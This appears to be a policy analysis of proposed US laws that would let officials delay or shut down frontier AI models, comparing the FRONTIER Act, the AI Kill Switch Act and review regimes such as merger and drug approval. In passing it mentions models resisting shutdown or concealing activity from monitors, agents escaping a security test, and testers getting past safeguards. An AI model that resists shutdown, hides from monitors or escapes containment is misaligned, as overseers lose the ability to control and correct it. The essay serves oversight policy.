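The simplest way to define which models the law covers is by the computing power used to train them. Developers can work this out in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained mainly to break into computers could fall below the threshold. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide, but somebody has to run them first, and if they are secret, as under the June executive order, a developer can't tell whether the law applies to it. A revenue threshold would exempt small companies, even those that publish the weights of dangerous models. Congress could require every developer above a computing threshold to notify the government, but let officials stop only the models that tests indicate are dangerous.

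Vague definitions can hold up a law for years. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, the "critical" incidents that companies had to report still had no settled definition.

A cabinet secretary can act quickly and has access to intelligence, but serves a president who may favour some companies. An independent commission with members from both parties is harder to pressure but slower, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several such commissions while they challenged their dismissals. Judges are the most independent, but they depend on officials and the company for technical evidence. One compromise would let a secretary stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

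The law must also set the standard of proof. If officials need only a plausible worry, they will catch some dangers early but block many harmless models. If they must show that a catastrophe is imminent, they will block fewer harmless models but may act too late. Requiring proof of safety from the developer would lead the developer to disclose what it knows, but nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

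The law could at least require officials to show that a model adds to the danger from those already on sale, which Anthropic disputed in the case of Fable 5. It could also require them to explain why a narrower order, such as one to block requests about hacking, would not be enough.

### What happens when time runs out

Other American reviews handle deadlines differently. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials who need longer can demand more information, and the wait then normally lasts until 30 days after both companies have supplied it. If officials do nothing before the wait ends, the companies may merge.

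The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs.

| | Merger review | Foreign-investment review | New drug approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies file? | Yes, for large mergers | Only for some sensitive deals | Yes |
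| Time for a decision | 30 days at first | 45 days at first | Target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs; the clock starts 60 days after submission if the active ingredient is new |
| Possible extension | Until 30 days after the companies supply more information | 45 days, then 15 in exceptional cases, then 15 for the president | Usually three months if the company adds major new evidence |
| If officials miss the deadline | Companies may merge | Nothing blocks the deal, but officials can return to it later | Company still can't sell the drug |
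| Who must prove what | Officials must persuade a judge to stop the merger | President must find credible evidence of a threat | Company must show that the drug is safe and effective |

Merger review is the best template for a short wait. Officials demand more information in only a few percent of cases, so most companies wait no more than a month. Many new versions of AI models add little danger, and a similar process could clear those quickly and leave officials more time to review the rest. The main difference is that a court can sometimes break up a merged company, but nobody can recall published weights, so letting a release go ahead because officials missed a deadline is riskier for open weights than for a hosted model.

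Foreign-investment review by CFIUS gives companies a reason to file even when they don't have to, because the government generally can't reopen a deal it has cleared. A developer that submits a model voluntarily could get similar protection, as long as the protection ended if someone discovered a new danger. The stages of a CFIUS review add up to at most 120 days, but the process can take longer because companies that expect a refusal often withdraw their application and file again, which starts a new review.

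If Congress copied the drug approval process in full, it would be too slow for AI, because a rival may match a frontier model within a few months. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports compulsory vetting but warns that agencies like the FDA can take years. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia used for years before Americans could buy it.

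The FDA has a more useful rule for clinical trials. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after submitting its plan, unless the agency objects, but can't sell the drug without approval. An AI law could apply the same rule to staged release. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could supply its chosen partners but would still need approval to publish the weights.

The right default also depends on how well Congress funds the reviewers. If a model is approved whenever the agency doesn't respond, an agency with too few testers will let dangerous models through. Requiring explicit approval means the same agency will hold up every company, and an official who wants to punish one can ignore its application. Sexton puts the annual budget of CAISI, the government's main testing body, at $15 million.

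### When a month's delay is worth it

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million. If a 30-day review has a 40% chance of preventing that harm, the review is worth $200 million. Each day of delay costs $10 million, so the review costs $300 million, which is more than it is worth.

| Chance of harm | Expected harm | Value of the review | Cost of 30 days | Net value |
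|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 million | $200 million | $300 million | −$100 million |
| 1.5% | $750 million | $300 million | $300 million | 0 |
| 2% | $1 billion | $400 million | $300 million | $100 million |

The result also depends heavily on the other numbers. If the review has only a 10% chance of preventing the harm, the chance of harm has to exceed 6% for the delay to be worthwhile. The break-even point also rises if the delay hurts people besides Larkfield, such as hospitals that want to use the model to find flaws in their software. Another $150 million of such costs would raise it from 1.5% to 2.25%.

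Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of disaster to within half a percentage point, but officials can average over the possibilities, and the average may be much higher than their best guess. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that Larkfield's model is fairly safe, with a 0.5% risk of the disaster, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a 15% risk. The average risk is 1.95%, so a 30-day review is worth $390 million, which is $90 million more than it costs.

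A shorter test may be better still. Suppose testers can tell within ten days which kind of model it is, at a cost of $100 million. Nine times out of ten, Larkfield can then release it. Otherwise, the review continues for another 20 days. The average cost falls to $120 million, while the benefit is still $300 million, because most of the value of the review came from the dangerous case. The net gain is $180 million, twice the gain from reviewing every model for 30 days. This is the economic argument for a short wait that officials can extend, though real testers would sometimes misclassify a model.

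Delay is more valuable when harm is irreversible. If Larkfield could withdraw a hosted model in time to avoid half the damage, a review of that model at a 2% risk would be worth only $200 million, less than it would cost. If Larkfield published the weights, it could not withdraw them, and the review would be worth $400 million. Delay also lets officials approve the release later, when they may know more.

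This kind of calculation is easy to abuse. A 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm produces the same expected harm as a 2% chance of $50 billion, so an official could justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough disaster. The law could guard against this by requiring officials to describe how the harm would happen and give evidence for each step.

### Reasons, secrets, appeals and expiry

A developer needs to know the reasons for an order immediately so that it can fix the model or challenge the decision. Telling the public lets customers plan and other developers check their own models, and it makes favouritism easier to spot. But a detailed explanation could help attackers, and publishing an accusation before anyone has checked it may damage the company. Security researchers often deal with a similar problem by reporting a software flaw privately and publishing the details after the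 manufacturer has had time to fix it. Officials could publish a short notice on the day of an order and a full account after the developer fixes the model.

Some evidence will be classified. President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farms in Oregon, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. That is a sensible minimum, but it does not help much if the important evidence is secret. A judge could read the secret evidence alone, but may struggle to find its weaknesses without hearing from the other side. Britain sometimes uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue for the person affected. Once they have seen it, they usually can't discuss it with that person, which would be a serious handicap in a case about how a model works.

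The quickest appeal is to the official who made the order, but that official is the least likely to admit a mistake. A court is more independent, but it has to act quickly to be useful. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, and a customer's lawsuit challenging them ended without a ruling. Congress could require a hearing within a few days and keep the order in force until then, so that a company could not release dangerous weights as soon as it filed an appeal.

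If an order to delay or withdraw a model has an expiry date, officials must make their case again to extend it. Without one, the company has to persuade them to reopen a decision they may prefer to forget. But the danger may outlast the order, and a company might wait for it to expire instead of fixing the model. Letting officials renew the order on fresh evidence would address this, but the standard of proof should probably rise with each renewal, or a temporary order could become permanent.

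### What the bills would do

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would license private verifiers, would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a narrower power and require companies to keep the technical means to shut their models down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

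| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| What officials must show | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | That a "covered incident" has already occurred |
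| Deadline | 30 days to decide after a company requests a hearing | Five days to answer a request for reconsideration |
| If officials miss it | Provisional order ends by day 45 | Request fails and the order stands |
| Published reasons | For final orders, renewals and cancellations | None required; Congress gets a report |
| Secrets | Redactions, which the Secretary must justify | Companies' nonpublic information stays confidential |
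| Appeal | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | None stated |

The FRONTIER Act has good rules for final orders but weak ones for temporary orders. A final order would have to come with written reasons and the conditions for lifting it. Before issuing one, the Secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement without publishing anything, though Congress would get a copy of the order within three days. The company could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order and share all the evidence behind it, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Except on some constitutional claims, courts could not intervene until there was a final order. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's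 models could therefore have happened under this bill without a public explanation or a ruling on whether the evidence justified it.

The bill's standard of proof is also looser than it sounds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A Secretary could therefore argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away. Judges might require more urgency, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be near.

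The Secretary would have to apply any published test methods before making a formal finding, but the emergency section does not require the department to publish any. This creates the wrong incentive, because the department would be freer to act if it published none.

Another clause would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some informal methods, since it covers any action with that purpose or effect and lets the company sue. But the clause applies only when officials act because of such a risk. Commerce based its letter to Anthropic on foreign military intelligence, so it could argue that a similar letter would still be lawful.

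The Kill Switch Act is better suited to withdrawing a model than to delaying one, because a shutdown order can only follow an incident. The incident could be ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or a model resisting shutdown or concealing its activity from a monitoring system. Concealment counts even if it does no damage, although the order must be proportionate. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company could pay up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed an order.

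That bill excludes events during "structured testing", which could exempt a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test. The government could argue, as a European Commission official has about the AI Act, that the exemption ends once the agents get out. The drafters could settle the matter by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

Neither bill can do much about weights that are already public. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with it, but not someone who downloaded the model and acted alone.

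### After the elections

By early December neither bill appeared to have reached a vote of the full House. Each will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring reported in November that Lieu planned to keep pushing for the Kill Switch Act.

Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, was rewriting the bill. They say her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders, so it is unclear whether the 45-day gap will remain.

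A rival bill may come from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. Hashim and Irwin report that in October they described a plan for a federal agency that would set standards, and for an "emergency switch" that would let the government shut models down. In November they and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a bill. A much more drastic proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

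Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republicans to reach 67 votes in the Senate and about 31 to reach 290 in the House. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks a strong AI bill could get 60 votes but would struggle to survive a veto. He sees signs that kill switches might have enough support in both parties. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

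### What reformers propose

Several groups that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI object to the present informal system. Sexton, writing for Third Way, wants a mandatory review of whether each frontier model is safe to release, and would bar any model that fails. His main criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that it doesn't require anyone to make this decision before a model reaches the public. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is closer to what he wants. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

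Sexton's plan to bar every model that fails an official review would give the government a standing veto, though he writes that this is not his aim. His better argument is that an open process with fixed rules is preferable to the veto he believes the White House already has. As the Larkfield example shows, spending 30 days on every model would be expensive if most were fairly safe, so his plan would work better with a quick first stage.

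The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones. Officials would have to disclose their actions, companies could challenge them in court, and Congress might be able to overrule them. But the Supreme Court held in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president, so overruling him would take a new law, and probably two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Congress could get much the same result by making every order expire unless Congress passed a law extending it.

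In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval because he expects it to lead to political interference and to regulators who serve the largest companies. But he thinks the informal system is worse, because an ordinary agency has to give public reasons and allow appeals. He wants a law limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and checks on the regulators.

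The action against Fable 5 supports Londoño's complaint about unclear standards, because Anthropic had cooperated and still did not know what would make the model too dangerous to sell. Londoño also argues that the case shows what happens to companies that refuse voluntary tests, but that is a poor reading, since he notes that Anthropic says it had worked with officials to test the model.

In a blueprint published in June, OpenAI proposed compulsory testing by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were late. Khan points out in an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Companies may also merge when officials miss a deadline, but merger officials can extend the wait and ask a judge to stop the deal. OpenAI's proposal is weak because it gives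 CAISI no such powers.

Khan also warns Congress not to override state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, risks doing that. Its section on state laws has no delayed start date, while large developers would have at least a year to publish the safety frameworks it requires. California's rules could therefore lapse months before their replacement took effect, although the bill refers to "new" state obligations, so a court might decide that existing ones survive.

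Khan reports that in June Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation, with the government able to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Its draft bill in September would instead leave that decision to a federal judge. The change would protect companies from an official with a grudge, which Anthropic has good reason to want.

The bill's high threshold of harm is a serious weakness of the second plan because, like the thresholds in the state laws, it could exclude an attack on a single hospital. The plan's reliance on judges is a lesser concern. Court action need not be slow, since American judges can grant a temporary restraining order within a day. Judges' limited knowledge of AI is a harder problem, but they can appoint an independent specialist.

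### A notice the public could read

Whichever agency gets the power could explain an order in about a page. In the hypothetical notice below, officials have restricted a model from Larkfield under a law that lets them act for 14 days before they need a judge's approval.

| Item | What the public reads | What officials withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | From 3 March, Larkfield must block requests about industrial control software. Customers keep every other function. | Nothing |
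| Authority | The Commerce Secretary signed the order under the emergency section of the AI law. | Nothing |
| Feared harm | People with little training could shut down water-treatment equipment. | The product and the flaw |
| Evidence | Government testers got past the safeguards in 14 of 200 attempts. Two rival models gave no comparable help in the same test. | The prompts and the model's answers |
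| Source | A company reported the problem and officials reproduced it. The company owns shares in Larkfield. | The company's name |
| Larkfield's reply | It accepts the test results but thinks that a new filter would be enough. | How the filter works |
| Narrower measures | Officials tried the filter. Testers still succeeded in 6 of 200 attempts. | The method that worked |
| Condition for lifting the order | No success in 300 attempts with new test questions. | The questions |
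| Expiry | 17 March, unless a judge extends the order. | Nothing |
| Appeal | A federal judge will hear Larkfield's objections on 8 March. | Classified evidence, which the judge will read |

An attacker who read this would learn that somebody had found a way past the safeguards, but not how. Even that would be useful to an attacker, so officials should publish it only after Larkfield has blocked the dangerous requests. Other readers would get much more from it. Customers could see that their own work was unaffected, a water company would know to check its equipment, and journalists could ask why a shareholder had reported the problem.

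A notice about an open-weight model would need to be more cautious, because people who had already downloaded the model could keep trying to get the dangerous answers. Officials might leave out the type of equipment until its manufacturer had fixed the flaw. They could still publish who made the decision, its legal basis, when it expires and how to appeal it, because those details would not help anyone attack a water plant.

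Officials could publish a shorter notice when they clear a model, giving the date they received the model, the kinds of danger they tested for and the date they finished. A developer that had waited 40 days could then see whether its rivals had waited ten.
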